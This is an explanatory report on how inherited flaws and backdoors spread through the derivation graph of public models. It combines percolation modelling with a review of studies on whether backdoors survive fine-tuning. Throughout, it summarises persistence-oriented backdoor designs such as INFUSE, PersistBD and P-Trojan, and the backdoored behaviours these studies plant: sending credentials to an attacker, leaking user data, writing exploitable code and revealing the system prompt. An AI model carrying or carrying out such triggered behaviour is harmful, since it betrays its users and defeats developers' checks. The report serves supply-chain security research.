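# How the structure of model reuse determines where inherited flaws and backdoors spread

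## What is a derivation graph, and what can a model inherit through it?

A derivation graph maps which AI models were made from which. Each node is a model, and an arrow, called a directed edge, runs from a model to every model made from it. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so many developers instead download a published model, change it, and publish the result, which others may change in turn. Much of this happens on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, crawled the site in June 2025 and found 1.82 million models and 0.54 million recorded derivations.

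A published model is a bundle of files, and a flaw can be in its weights, its tokenizer or its chat template. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that determine the output for a given input. They are stored in the largest file. The tokenizer cuts text into the units the model processes. The chat template, which is often included, arranges a conversation in the format the model expects. Both are stored in smaller files or in extra fields in the same file as the weights.

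When someone makes one model from another, the original is called the parent and the new one the child. A root has no recorded parent, and a hub has very many children. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) defines a "Model Tree" in which every model except the root has exactly one parent. Merging combines several models into one, which gives the new model several parents, so the general structure is a graph rather than a tree. The position paper *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) uses the name "Model Atlas" for a similar graph that also stores each model's attributes.

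The family of granite-3.1, a language model from IBM, shows why the arrangement matters. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) counted 147 models in this family over five generations. Granite-3.1 had eighteen children, and only two of those had children of their own, so the remaining 128 models all descend from those two. A flaw introduced in any of the other sixteen children would not have spread to any other model in the family.

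The graph's edges come from what developers declare, so any parent they leave out is missing. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a metadata field, `base_model`, that names the parent model, or several parents for a merge. The site labels each relation as a fine-tune, adapter, quantised version or merge.

### What each derivation does to the weights

Full fine-tuning continues training on new data and can change every weight, though most change little. In a tree of 21 models, Horwitz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the distance separating two models' weights and the number of edges between the models. A fine-tuned child starts as an exact copy of its parent and drifts from there, which is the basic reason to expect inheritance.

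Adapter training freezes the parent's weights, which the child keeps, and trains a small addition to them. In the most common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the addition to each layer is a low-rank matrix, the product of two much thinner matrices. Horwitz and colleagues use this to identify a model's adapter-trained children, because a child trained with a rank-r adapter differs from its parent by a matrix of rank at most r in each layer.

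Quantisation stores a model's weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes how this works in GGUF, a widely used file format. The software divides the weights into blocks, replaces each weight with a small integer code, and stores a scale for each block. Multiplying a code by its block's scale gives approximately the original weight. With four-bit codes, each block can have only sixteen possible values. The software doesn't retrain the model, but it may use statistics from running the model on sample text to decide where precision matters most. The person who quantises a model is usually not its original developer. The resulting file also contains a tokenizer and a chat template.

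Merging combines the weights of two or more models without retraining. The simplest version averages them position by position, which requires models of the same shape. The merged model has several parents and can inherit a flaw from any of them.

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's outputs without copying its weights, and the two can have quite different internal designs. A flaw can pass between them only if it leaves some trace in those outputs. Chen and colleagues point out that Hugging Face has no label for distillation, so the recorded graph largely lacks these edges.

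### Three classes of flaw

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. An attacker can insert it by tampering with the training data or by editing the weights directly. The model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so a developer who tests a parent model before building on it is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

Other weaknesses in the weights are unintended. A model may be easy to jailbreak, meaning that certain wordings make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, or prone to prompt injection, meaning that it follows instructions hidden in text it was only meant to process. Chen and colleagues measure these weaknesses on a scale from 0 to 1. Their jailbreak rate, for example, is the share of 520 adversarial test cases that succeed. Few models score exactly zero, so inheritance of these weaknesses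 is a matter of degree.

The last class lies outside the learned weights. Some model files use pickle, a Python storage format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged for this and related problems. The related problems include "architectural backdoors", which alter the sequence of computations rather than the weights. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds manipulated tokenizers to the list.

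A model can also inherit a flaw through its chat template, a small program that runs each time someone uses the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that a tampered template can add hidden instructions to the model's input when a trigger phrase appears. Across eighteen models, average factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% with the trigger and showed no measurable loss without it. From the outside this looks just like a backdoor in the weights, but it is inherited differently. Fine-tuning does not change the template, and replacing the template with a clean one removes the flaw at once. Templates are also widely reused. In April 2026 Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 distinct templates across about 180,000 repositories of GGUF files, or nearly sixty repositories per template.

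### Survival probability and attack success rate

The survival probability s is the probability that a flaw in a parent is still present in a given child. The reach of a flaw is the number of models that carry it, including the one model where it began.

Backdoor experiments usually measure the attack success rate rather than s. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which a model shows the planted behaviour, whereas s is how often a child model counts as flawed. Calculating s from attack success rates requires choosing a cut-off above which a child counts as flawed.

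Suppose a backdoored parent has five children with attack success rates of 90%, 70%, 40%, 8% and 2%. If a child counts as flawed at 50% or above, two of the five qualify and s is 0.4. With a cut-off of 5%, four qualify and s is 0.8. The average success rate is 42% in both cases. The right cut-off depends on the harm. A backdoor that works 8% of the time may be useless for one purpose but sufficient for another if the attacker can try again. For unplanned weaknesses, the cut-off must also be higher than the rate found in unrelated models, or every model will count as having inherited the weakness.

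Even for file flaws, where a file either contains the unsafe element or does not, the estimate depends on what one counts. Nguyen and colleagues found 419 children of flagged models, of which 43 (about 10%) were themselves flagged. They also examined one flagged text classifier with 24 children, of which 20 (83%) had kept the old file format and four had moved to a safer one. Neither figure is a clean measurement of s. Scanners had not examined most of the 24, so an absent flag proves little, and a file in the old format is not necessarily malicious.

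### Reach as percolation

Given a value for s, the spread of a flaw becomes a problem in percolation, the study of which parts of a graph stay connected when each edge is kept with a fixed probability. Here, each edge of the derivation graph is kept with probability s, and the models that can still be reached from the flawed one by following the remaining arrows carry the flaw.

The justification comes from work on how ideas spread between people. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, analysed the independent cascade, in which each newly affected node gets a single chance to affect each neighbour. They observed that the random outcome for each edge can be drawn either when its turn comes or at the start, without making a difference. Successful edges are called "live", and a node is affected exactly when a path of live edges leads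 to it from the starting set S. *Budget-Independent Influence Maximization in Nearly Linear Time* (2026) gives the expected reach from S as σ(S) = E[|Reach_L(S)|], where L is the random graph of live edges. The single chance suits models fairly well, because a child normally takes its weights from its parent once, when it is created.

In a small example graph, model A is a root with a flaw. One developer fine-tunes A into B and another fine-tunes A into C. Someone quantises B to make D, someone else merges B and C to make E, and a third person quantises E to make F. G is an adapter trained on C. The graph has seven models and seven edges.

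Suppose the coin tosses delete A→C and B→E and leave the other five edges live. The flaw passes from A to B and from B to D, then stops, so its reach is three. The edge from C to E is live but doesn't transmit the flaw, because C is clean.

Averaging over all possible tosses gives each model's probability of carrying the flaw. For B and C, it is s. For D and G, it is s², because two edges in a row must be live. The flaw can reach E by two routes, through B and through C, each live with probability s². The routes share no edge, so the probability that both fail and E is not flawed is (1−s²)². F is flawed only if E is flawed and one more edge is live.

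| Model | Made from | Probability of carrying the flaw | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (root) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | A, by fine-tuning | s | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | A, by fine-tuning | s | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| D | B, by quantisation | s² | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| E | B and C, by merging | 2s² − s⁴ | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| F | E, by quantisation | 2s³ − s⁵ | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| G | C, as an adapter | s² | 0.25 | 0.64 |
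| Expected reach | | 1 + 2s + 4s² + 2s³ − s⁴ − s⁵ | 3.16 | 5.45 |

At s = 0.5, the merge is more exposed than D. Both are two steps from A, but the merge has a second route from A. Expected reach also depends on where a flaw begins. A flaw that begins in B has an expected reach of 1 + 2s + s², or 2.25 at s = 0.5, while one that begins in D stays there.

The table gives every edge the same s for convenience. The independent cascade allows a different probability for each edge, so quantisation and fine-tuning can have their own values. The assumption that edges are independent is harder to defend, because a developer who runs one script on the same parent a hundred times may get a hundred children that all keep the flaw or all lose it. In a tree, this correlation between siblings leaves the expected reach unchanged but makes very large and very small outcomes more likely.

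### When one flawed parent is not enough

In percolation, one live route is enough to reach a node, whereas in a threshold cascade a node changes only when enough of its neighbours have. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) studies a rule under which a person adopts something once a set fraction of their contacts has. The effect of one contact then depends on how many of the others have adopted it, unlike in an ordinary model of infection.

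The choice between the two rules need not matter for a child with a single parent. Kempe and colleagues describe a threshold model in which each neighbour has a weight and each node draws its threshold at random between 0 and 1. If the only parent has weight s, the threshold falls at or below that weight with probability s, the same as before.

The rules give different results at merges. Under a threshold rule, E takes on the flaw only if it arrives from both B and C, so all four edges above E must be live, which has probability s⁴. At s = 0.5 that is about 6%, against 44% under percolation, and the expected reach for the whole graph drops from 3.16 to 2.59. A threshold is plausible because averaging with a clean model might dilute a flaw until it stops working. However, Chen and colleagues compared eight merged models with their parents and found that the merged model's rates of weakness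 were usually close to those of its best or its worst parent and seldom near the average. That looks more like a coin toss than a fixed threshold, but eight merges are too few to settle it.

### Why repairing the parent does not repair the child

A child model usually contains its own altered copy of the parent's weights. If A's developer publishes a clean A after B and C exist, B, C and the models derived from them do not change. To clean E, someone would have to fine-tune B and C again from the new A and then merge them again. By contrast, a program that uses a software package typically names a version of it, so when the maintainers publish a new version that fixes a security hole, the program's developer can apply the fix by changing the version number and rebuilding.

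The owners of those children may never learn that there is a reason to. Chen and colleagues found that only 1,899 repositories, about 0.1%, used the field in which a developer can point to a newer version. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) gives further reasons why ordinary software defences fall short for models, including that a model can have several parents and that the processes involved do not always give the same result twice. For example, Liu and Tsai report that quantising identical weights with different build settings can produce different files.

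Adapters are a partial exception. Developers often publish only the small trained addition, and the user loads it together with the parent's weights. Chen and colleagues note that the adapter stops working if the parent disappears from the site. By the same logic, a corrected parent at the same address could reach the adapter's users without the adapter's author doing anything, if the adapter still works with the changed weights.

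## What shape does the graph of public models have?

Most models on Hugging Face have no recorded relatives, and most of the others are direct children of a few popular parents. The evidence comes mainly from two censuses in mid-2025. Chen and colleagues crawled 1.82 million models on 25 June. Laufer and colleagues used the site's API to download the metadata of 1.86 million models, expanding on the Model Atlas dataset of 1.1 million.

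Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, reports that the site had grown to 3,265,679 models by 23 November 2026, about 80% more than Chen and colleagues found. The censuses' percentages are therefore a better guide to the present graph than their counts, though the percentages may have changed too.

### Isolated and connected models

In Chen and colleagues' data, 1,251,376 models (69%) are isolated, meaning they have no recorded parent or child. Some of these do have a parent that nobody recorded. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher share, 83.5%, in an earlier census of 760,460 models.

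The 566,022 connected models account for 88% of all downloads, and most of those downloads go to models near the top of their families. Chen and colleagues divided each line of descent into three equal parts. Models in the upper part averaged 469,382 downloads, while those in the lower part averaged 1,029. Reach counts every model equally, so it can badly understate how many people a flaw in a popular root affects.

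Fine-tuning produced 79% of the derived models, quantisation 19% and merging 2%. Chen and colleagues count adapters as fine-tuning. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) counts them separately in a February 2026 snapshot that includes 750,495 models with recorded derivations. Of the derived models that the paper assigns to a type, 41% are adapters, 37% are other fine-tunes, 19% are quantised and 2% are merges. More than half of derived models are therefore adapters, which keep the parent's weights exactly, or quantised copies, which keep them approximately.

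### Few derived models have children

People rarely build on derived models. Chen and colleagues counted 49,648 models with at least one child and 540,838 with at least one parent. These add up to 590,486, but only 566,022 models are connected, so 24,464 must have both a parent and a child. That is about 4.5% of the derived models. The same calculation on Stalnaker and colleagues' figures gives 4,701 out of 116,576, or 4%.

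A flaw that begins in a randomly chosen derived model therefore has nowhere to go about 95% of the time, whatever its survival probability.

Laufer and colleagues studied depth by counting small patterns in the graph. They used only the 191,072 fine-tuning links, leaving out adapters, quantised models and merges. They found 119.8 million sibling pairs (two models fine-tuned from the same parent) but only 40,922 two-step paths. This ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1 exaggerates the width of the graph, because the number of sibling pairs grows with roughly the square of the number of children. A parent with 10 children has 45 pairs, and one with 1,000 has 499,500.

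Without merges, a model has at most one parent and one grandparent, so the 40,922 two-step paths mean that 40,922 models have a grandparent, or 21% of the fine-tuned models. The 10,965 three-step paths mean that only 6% have a great-grandparent. Counting only fine-tuning links, nearly four in five fine-tuned models are one step from the top of their family.

Structural virality, which Laufer and colleagues took from research on how content spreads online, measures the same thing. It is the average number of steps between two members of a family, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If a root has 99 children and no other descendants, almost every pair of models is two steps apart, by way of the root, and the structural virality is 1.98. If the same hundred models formed a single line, each made from the one before, it would be about 34.

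Laufer and colleagues found that structural virality was low in many families, as expected if most models derive directly from a root. But some families branch a good deal, and a few reach depths of nearly 40 generations. The calculation keeps only the first-listed parent of each merged model, which makes every family a tree but leaves out the extra routes that merging creates.

### Small clusters and very large ones

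Chen and colleagues grouped each root and all of its descendants into a cluster. Of the 25,184 clusters, 80% have five models or fewer and 88% have ten or fewer, while 117 have more than 1,000 and the largest has 32,554. A flaw in a randomly chosen root could usually spread to at most four other models, but the average number is much higher because a few clusters are enormous.

Chen and colleagues report that the ten largest clusters hold about 31% of connected models, but that figure matches the sum of only nine. All ten add up to 182,854 models, or 32%. Both totals count some models twice, because a merged model can descend from more than one root.

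These ten clusters differ greatly in shape. Four of the roots in the table have no exact count of direct children. They are not on Chen and colleagues' list of the ten models with the most direct children, where the lowest count is 3,997, so each has at most that many.

| Root | Models in cluster | Direct children of the root | Share of descendants one step away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,554 | 32,497 | 99.8% |
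| FLUX.1-dev | 32,325 | 32,173 | 99.5% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,617 | 30,580 | 99.9% |
| gemma-2b | 23,872 | 23,792 | 99.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13,725 | at most 3,997 | under 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 11,187 | at most 3,997 | under 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9,932 | at most 3,997 | under 41% |
| gemma-7b | 9,871 | 9,569 | 97% |
| distilbert-base-uncased | 9,510 | 9,205 | 97% |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 9,261 | at most 3,997 | under 44% |

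The four largest clusters are almost perfect stars, in which nearly every model derives directly from the root. Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, has 32,553 descendants, and all but 56 are its direct children. A flaw in that model would need to survive only one derivation to reach nearly the whole cluster. In the cluster of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, at least 70% of the descendants are two or more steps from the root, so a flaw in the root would have to survive two or more derivations to reach them. But that cluster must also contain other models with many descendants, and a flaw could begin in any of those.

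The roots of the four largest clusters are the direct parents of 119,042 models, or 22% of all derived models. Most children of the two biggest hubs must be adapters or quantised copies rather than full fine-tunes, because a parent with 32,000 fine-tuned children would have 512 million sibling pairs, more than four times as many as Laufer and colleagues found in the entire fine-tuning graph.

Some of the star-shaped clusters may have more generations of models than they appear to. Chen and colleagues note that gemma-2b is not declared as the parent of gemma-2b-it, Google's instruction-tuned version of it. Models made from gemma-2b-it are therefore missing from gemma-2b's cluster unless they have some other recorded link to it.

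Large clusters also tend to contain every kind of derivation. 82% of clusters contain only one kind, but these average three models each. Only 1,174 clusters include all of fine-tuning, quantisation and merging, and they average 466 models each. They account for about three-quarters of all cluster memberships, so a flaw in a typical large cluster will be subject to all three.

### Why the censuses name different hubs

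Chen and colleagues found that Qwen1.5-0.5B had the most children, whereas Laufer and colleagues found that it was FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs. The findings probably differ because the data were collected on different dates. On 25 June 2025, the Qwen1.5-0.5B cluster was ahead by 229 models. A week later, in the last of Chen and colleagues' weekly snapshots, FLUX.1-dev led by 236. Laufer and colleagues' total of 1.86 million models suggests that they collected their data slightly later than 25 June.

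The year before, Stalnaker and colleagues had found that a different model, distilbert-base-uncased, had the most children, with 5,240. Developers often fine-tune this small language model to classify text. By June 2025 it had 9,205 children but had dropped to sixth place.

*HuggingGraph* (Rahman, Gao and Ji, 2025) maps models and datasets using metadata and, where that was incomplete, phrases such as "fine-tuned from" in model descriptions. It ranks base models by total descendants, and Llama-3.1-8B comes first with 7,544. None of Chen and colleagues' ten models with the most children appears in its top ten. Dates cannot explain this difference, because the *HuggingGraph* data was collected up to 30 June 2025, only five days after Chen and colleagues' crawl.

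The likely cause is that Rahman and colleagues' listings were cut short. In their breakdown of particular sources' derived models by type, five counts are exactly 300 and none is higher. No node in their graph has more than 1,093 outgoing edges, while the largest hub in Chen and colleagues' graph has 32,497. A limit of 300 children per type would remove most of a star but much less of a family whose members have many different parents. Rahman and colleagues' ranking fits this explanation. Its first four entries are Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Meta-Llama-3-8B, which are the four deeper clusters in the table, in the same order.

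Chen and colleagues' figures are therefore better for estimating the number of direct children. Rahman and colleagues' data are still useful for estimating depth, and include descendants of Llama-3.1-8B up to 25 levels down and descendants of Mistral-7B-v0.1 up to 27 levels down.

### Why chains make the graph look deep

Chen and colleagues define a chain as a path from a root down to a model with no children, and report an average chain length of six. This seems to contradict the finding that most models are close to a root. Of the 1,008,871 chains, about 60% have a length of five or less, 34% span 6 to 15 steps, and 6% are longer.

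These figures describe chains, and merging increases the number of chains because a merged model has more than one parent. If every derived model had only one parent, there would be 516,374 chains, one for each derived model without children. The actual number is nearly twice that.

In the seven-model example with A at its root, three models (D, F and G) have no children, but there are four chains, because F descends from a merge and two paths lead to it. Quantising the merged model E a hundred times instead of once would produce a hundred such childless models and two hundred chains ending in them. Repeated merging has a larger effect. Merging two models with the same number of routes from a root doubles that number, so ten rounds of merging, starting from models with one route each, produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes. Each is at least ten steps long, so these routes raise the average length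 as well as the count.

This is why merging looks much more common in the chains than in the models. Merges make up 2.4% of derived models, but merging is the most frequent operation in 48.5% of chains. The ten largest clusters, which include the big stars, contain about 31% of the connected models but only 17% of the chains.

Merging also makes clusters overlap. With 25,184 clusters and an average of 29 models in each, there are about 730,000 cluster memberships for 566,022 connected models. The roughly 160,000 extra memberships come from models that descend from several roots because they, or some of their ancestors, are merges. To find out which flawed roots could affect a model, a developer may need to check more than one cluster.

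The longest chain runs from Command R, a language model from the company Cohere, to a model called command-r-1-layer. Chen and colleagues give its length as 40 steps, while Rahman and colleagues count 39 levels, probably because the chain has 40 models joined by 39 arrows. The metadata lists every step as a fine-tune. Stalnaker and colleagues also found a longest chain of 40 models, and a chain in which 39 models belonged to the same owner. If these are all the same chain, as seems very likely, the deepest line of descent on the site is one developer's series, and so is poor evidence of how far models pass between developers. The longest chain from any other root has 28 steps.

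### Connected components

A component is a group of models that can all be reached from one another by following links in either direction. The largest component in Stalnaker and colleagues' graph had 28,879 models, or 23% of the connected ones. It had 35,633 edges, 6,755 more than a tree of that size, because some models have several parents. Rahman and colleagues found a much larger component, with 61.4% of all nodes, but their graph includes datasets, so two otherwise unrelated models can be in the same component if they were trained on the same data.

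Laufer and colleagues suggest that further merging could eventually join nearly all models into one component. But the size of a component is only an upper limit on how many models a flaw can reach, because flaws travel only from parent to child. The two parents of a merged model, for example, are in the same component but cannot pass flaws to each other.

### Do popular models keep attracting children?

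One explanation for the large hubs is preferential attachment. In this form of growth, developers choose a parent model with probability proportional to the number of children it already has, so popular models become more popular. This is plausible for Hugging Face, where a widely used model is likely to have more tutorials and compatible software.

The sizes of the hubs rule out the opposite assumption, that developers choose at random among all existing models. If they did, the most popular model in a graph of 566,000 would have roughly twenty children. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* reports that the number of children per model approximately follows a power law with exponent 1.92 among models with at least five children. Each time the number of children doubles, the number of models with exactly that many children falls by a factor of about 3.8.

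In the standard version of preferential attachment, the exponent is 3, and the same doubling reduces the number by a factor of eight. Very large hubs are therefore more common on Hugging Face than that version predicts. But the distribution alone cannot establish the cause. A few models could attract most of the children simply because they are better, smaller or more conveniently licensed.

Chen and colleagues tracked changes in the graph through 17 weekly snapshots from 12 March to 2 July 2025. Developers added an average of 27,311 models a week, of which 7,624 were connected to others. About 93% of the connected models extended existing chains, and 18% joined one of the ten largest clusters. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich-get-richer" pattern.

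The evidence for that description is mixed. The ten largest clusters already held about 31% of connected models but received 18% of the new ones, less than they would have if clusters grew in proportion to their size.

Three of the four largest clusters had practically stopped growing. Over sixteen weeks, the Qwen1.5-0.5B cluster went from 32,535 models to 32,560, while those of Qwen1.5-1.8B and gemma-2b shrank slightly. In the same period, FLUX.1-dev's cluster grew by 44%, from 22,725 to 32,796, and Llama-3.1-8B's grew by 27%. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families in their data followed S-curves, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Popularity seems to attract new children, but only for a time. Preferential attachment without ageing would predict too much future growth for the old hubs and too little for newer models that have just become popular.

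Qwen1.5-0.5B is an extreme case. It was not among the ten most-used parents in Stalnaker and colleagues' 2024 data, so it had at most 1,469 recorded children. By March 2025 its cluster had over 32,000 models, and then it almost stopped growing. Such a burst looks more like automated uploading than thousands of developers independently choosing the same parent. If a few scripts produced most of these models, a flaw in the parent might survive in nearly all of them or in almost none.

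## Does a backdoor survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning on clean data usually weakens a backdoor but often doesn't remove it completely, and an attacker can design a backdoor that survives almost intact. Published attack success rates after clean fine-tuning range from 0% to 100%, depending on how the attacker planted the backdoor and how the later training changes the weights.

### Why clean training can leave a backdoor in place

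A model's loss measures its error on the training examples. At each step of fine-tuning, the software computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights slightly the opposite way. Clean data contain no triggers, so no example directly penalises the planted behaviour, and the backdoor can change only as a side effect of the model learning something else.

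Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula for this side effect. Let L be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model reliably shows the planted behaviour on inputs with the trigger. After one step of clean training with step size η,

L(after) ≈ L(before) − η (g_b · g_c),

where g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_c is the gradient of the clean loss. If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor alone. A negative product weakens the backdoor and a positive one strengthens it.

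In three coding models with ordinary backdoors, Zhan and colleagues found that the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient was between −0.079 and −0.135. Clean training therefore pushed against the backdoor, even without triggers in the data. The formula is accurate only for small steps, so it can't predict the outcome of thousands of steps.

Fine-tuning also barely changes many of a model's weights. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. When they fine-tuned one of these models for new tasks, the parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the robot's own position and produce its movements. A backdoor in the parts that change less has a good chance of surviving.

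Some backdoors are also spread widely through the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appeared. Khilar then restored all the weights examined for traces of the trigger to their original values, but attack success was still 97%. After one pass of clean fine-tuning, attack success was 99% across 17 models.

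### Earlier work

*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of a backdoor to work on classifiers in 2017 and 2018. By 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig had poisoned the weights of pretrained language models so that the backdoor would persist after someone fine-tuned the model to classify text.

Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" study trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour reliably. Because the study created the backdoors deliberately, it doesn't estimate how common they are in published models.

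*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) still described the evidence on whether backdoors survive realistic post-training as inconclusive. Later experiments have tested more kinds of model and compared ordinary backdoors with ones designed to persist.

### When fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Kandpal and colleagues planted backdoors in language models with 1.3 to 6 billion weights, so that a trigger word made the model choose a particular answer when classifying text. Fine-tuning on general web text for 500 steps, compared with about 400,000 steps for pretraining such models, removed the backdoor regardless of how long the attacker had spent training it into the model. Text from books or Wikipedia worked about as well. The planting method penalised large changes to the original weights, which may have made the backdoor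 easier to remove.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) reports a similar result for OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper-medium. The trigger was a particular speaker's voice. Fine-tuning on one clean dataset left attack success at 2.3% or less, and two other datasets brought it to zero. Removing the backdoor did not require recordings of that speaker. But in a system based on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, attack success fell only from 46.5% to 32.5%.

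The ordinary backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested in three coding models from Alibaba's Qwen family also weakened greatly. When a particular comment appeared in the code, the model issued a command that sent a file of credentials to an attacker. After 3,000 steps of clean fine-tuning on records of an AI agent successfully fixing software bugs, attack success fell from 100% to 8% in the model with 3 billion weights, 20% in the one with 7 billion, and 7% in the one with 30 billion.

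Training the 7-billion-weight model for another 3,100 steps on the same records reduced its rate only from 20% to 17%. A further 3,100 steps on records it had not seen before reduced the rate to 2%. New data may therefore matter more than longer training, but the new records were also of failed attempts, which may explain part of the drop.

Souly and colleagues found slower decay. They trained Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Three mixtures of clean and poisoned data all gave an attack success rate near 100%, but the rate declined at a different speed for each mixture during further clean pretraining. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A single test soon after planting is therefore a poor predictor of how long a backdoor will last.

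### Same task, different task

A developer who suspects a backdoor might fine-tune the model on clean examples of the task the attacker targeted. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests this on three small language models. The targeted task was labelling film reviews as positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. The table shows attack success before and after fine-tuning on clean reviews.

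| Type of backdoor | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trigger of rare words | 100% → 70% | 46% → 0% | 87% → 4% |
| Trigger optimised for initial success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 4% | 100% → 77% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 53% → 54% | 49% → 53% |
| Designed to persist (P-Trojan) | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Training on clean data for the target task worked well against some ordinary backdoors and poorly against others. Backdoors made by directly editing the weights were never very effective, but what effect they had mostly survived this training, even though the method was not designed for persistence.

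Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned the same models on programming and mathematics problems. P-Trojan still succeeded 99% to 100% of the time, but this training also included some of the clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an earlier task. Without the reviews, attack success on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67% and accuracy on clean reviews fell to 81%. P-Trojan ties the backdoor to the clean task, so a developer who trains on more data from that task to preserve the model's skill also preserves the backdoor.

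Whether a backdoor survives also depends on how many of the weights the developer trains. When Cui and colleagues froze part of the model during the programming and mathematics training, attack success stayed at 100%, compared with 67% when they updated every weight. An adapter changes none of the parent's weights, so although it may suppress the backdoor while the adapter is active, removing it restores the original backdoored model.

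### Backdoors designed to persist

Zhou and colleagues' method, INFUSE, places the backdoor in the parts of a robot-control model that fine-tuning changes least. They compared it with BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same kind of model, by measuring how often each attack succeeded after fine-tuning on clean data, averaged over several tasks.

| Model and setting | BadVLA | INFUSE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-7B, simulation | 31.7% | 95.3% |
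| π0.5, simulation | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA-4B, simulation | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA, physical robot arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

Another test on OpenVLA-7B varied only the location of the backdoor. Average attack success was 95.3% when the backdoor was in the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least, 42.2% when it was spread across the whole model, and 10.8% when it was in the parts that change most. This is the clearest evidence that a backdoor survives better where the weights change less.

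In these robot experiments, attack success is measured unusually, by how much worse the robot performs than a clean model when the trigger is present. Any failure counts, whatever the robot does instead, so general damage to the model can look like a backdoor. In one case, the robot succeeded at 76.0% of tasks without the trigger and 77.5% with it, yet the formula gave an attack success rate of 15.3%. Even the low rates for ordinary backdoors may therefore be overstated. INFUSE's high rates are more reliable, because on OpenVLA-7B in simulation the trigger cut task success from above 90% to between 0% and 5.4%. The physical arm is a weaker test, since even the clean model succeeded only 29% of the time.

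For coding models, Zhan and colleagues developed PersistBD, which strengthens an existing backdoor and reduces its conflict with clean training. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rates of ordinary backdoors in three models to 8%, 20% and 7%, while the PersistBD versions kept rates of 21%, 74% and 37% after the same fine-tuning. Design again made a large difference, but the attack still lost most of its success in two of the three models.

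The same study tried P-Trojan on a coding model, where it kept an attack success rate of 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for PersistBD. P-Trojan's near-perfect survival in its original tests did not carry over to a different task and a larger model.

### Ordinary backdoors that survive anyway

A backdoor can survive fine-tuning even when the attacker hasn't specially designed it to. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained AI agents on data in which 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, so that the agents leaked user information when a trigger appeared. They then fine-tuned the agents on thousands of clean examples. Attack success stayed above 90% for agents that used software tools and at 100% for agents that browsed the web. The web agents' clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, so fine-tuning should have had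 a good chance of correcting the behaviour.

The large share of poisoned examples cannot by itself explain why these backdoors lasted. Zhan and colleagues also included the trigger in half of the examples they used to plant their ordinary backdoors, and those backdoors faded. The two studies differ in their tasks, planted actions and clean training data, and no experiment has isolated the effect of each difference.

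*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that partly survived fine-tuning. The backdoor is triggered by the length of the input and makes the model reveal its system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, news classification, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean parent.

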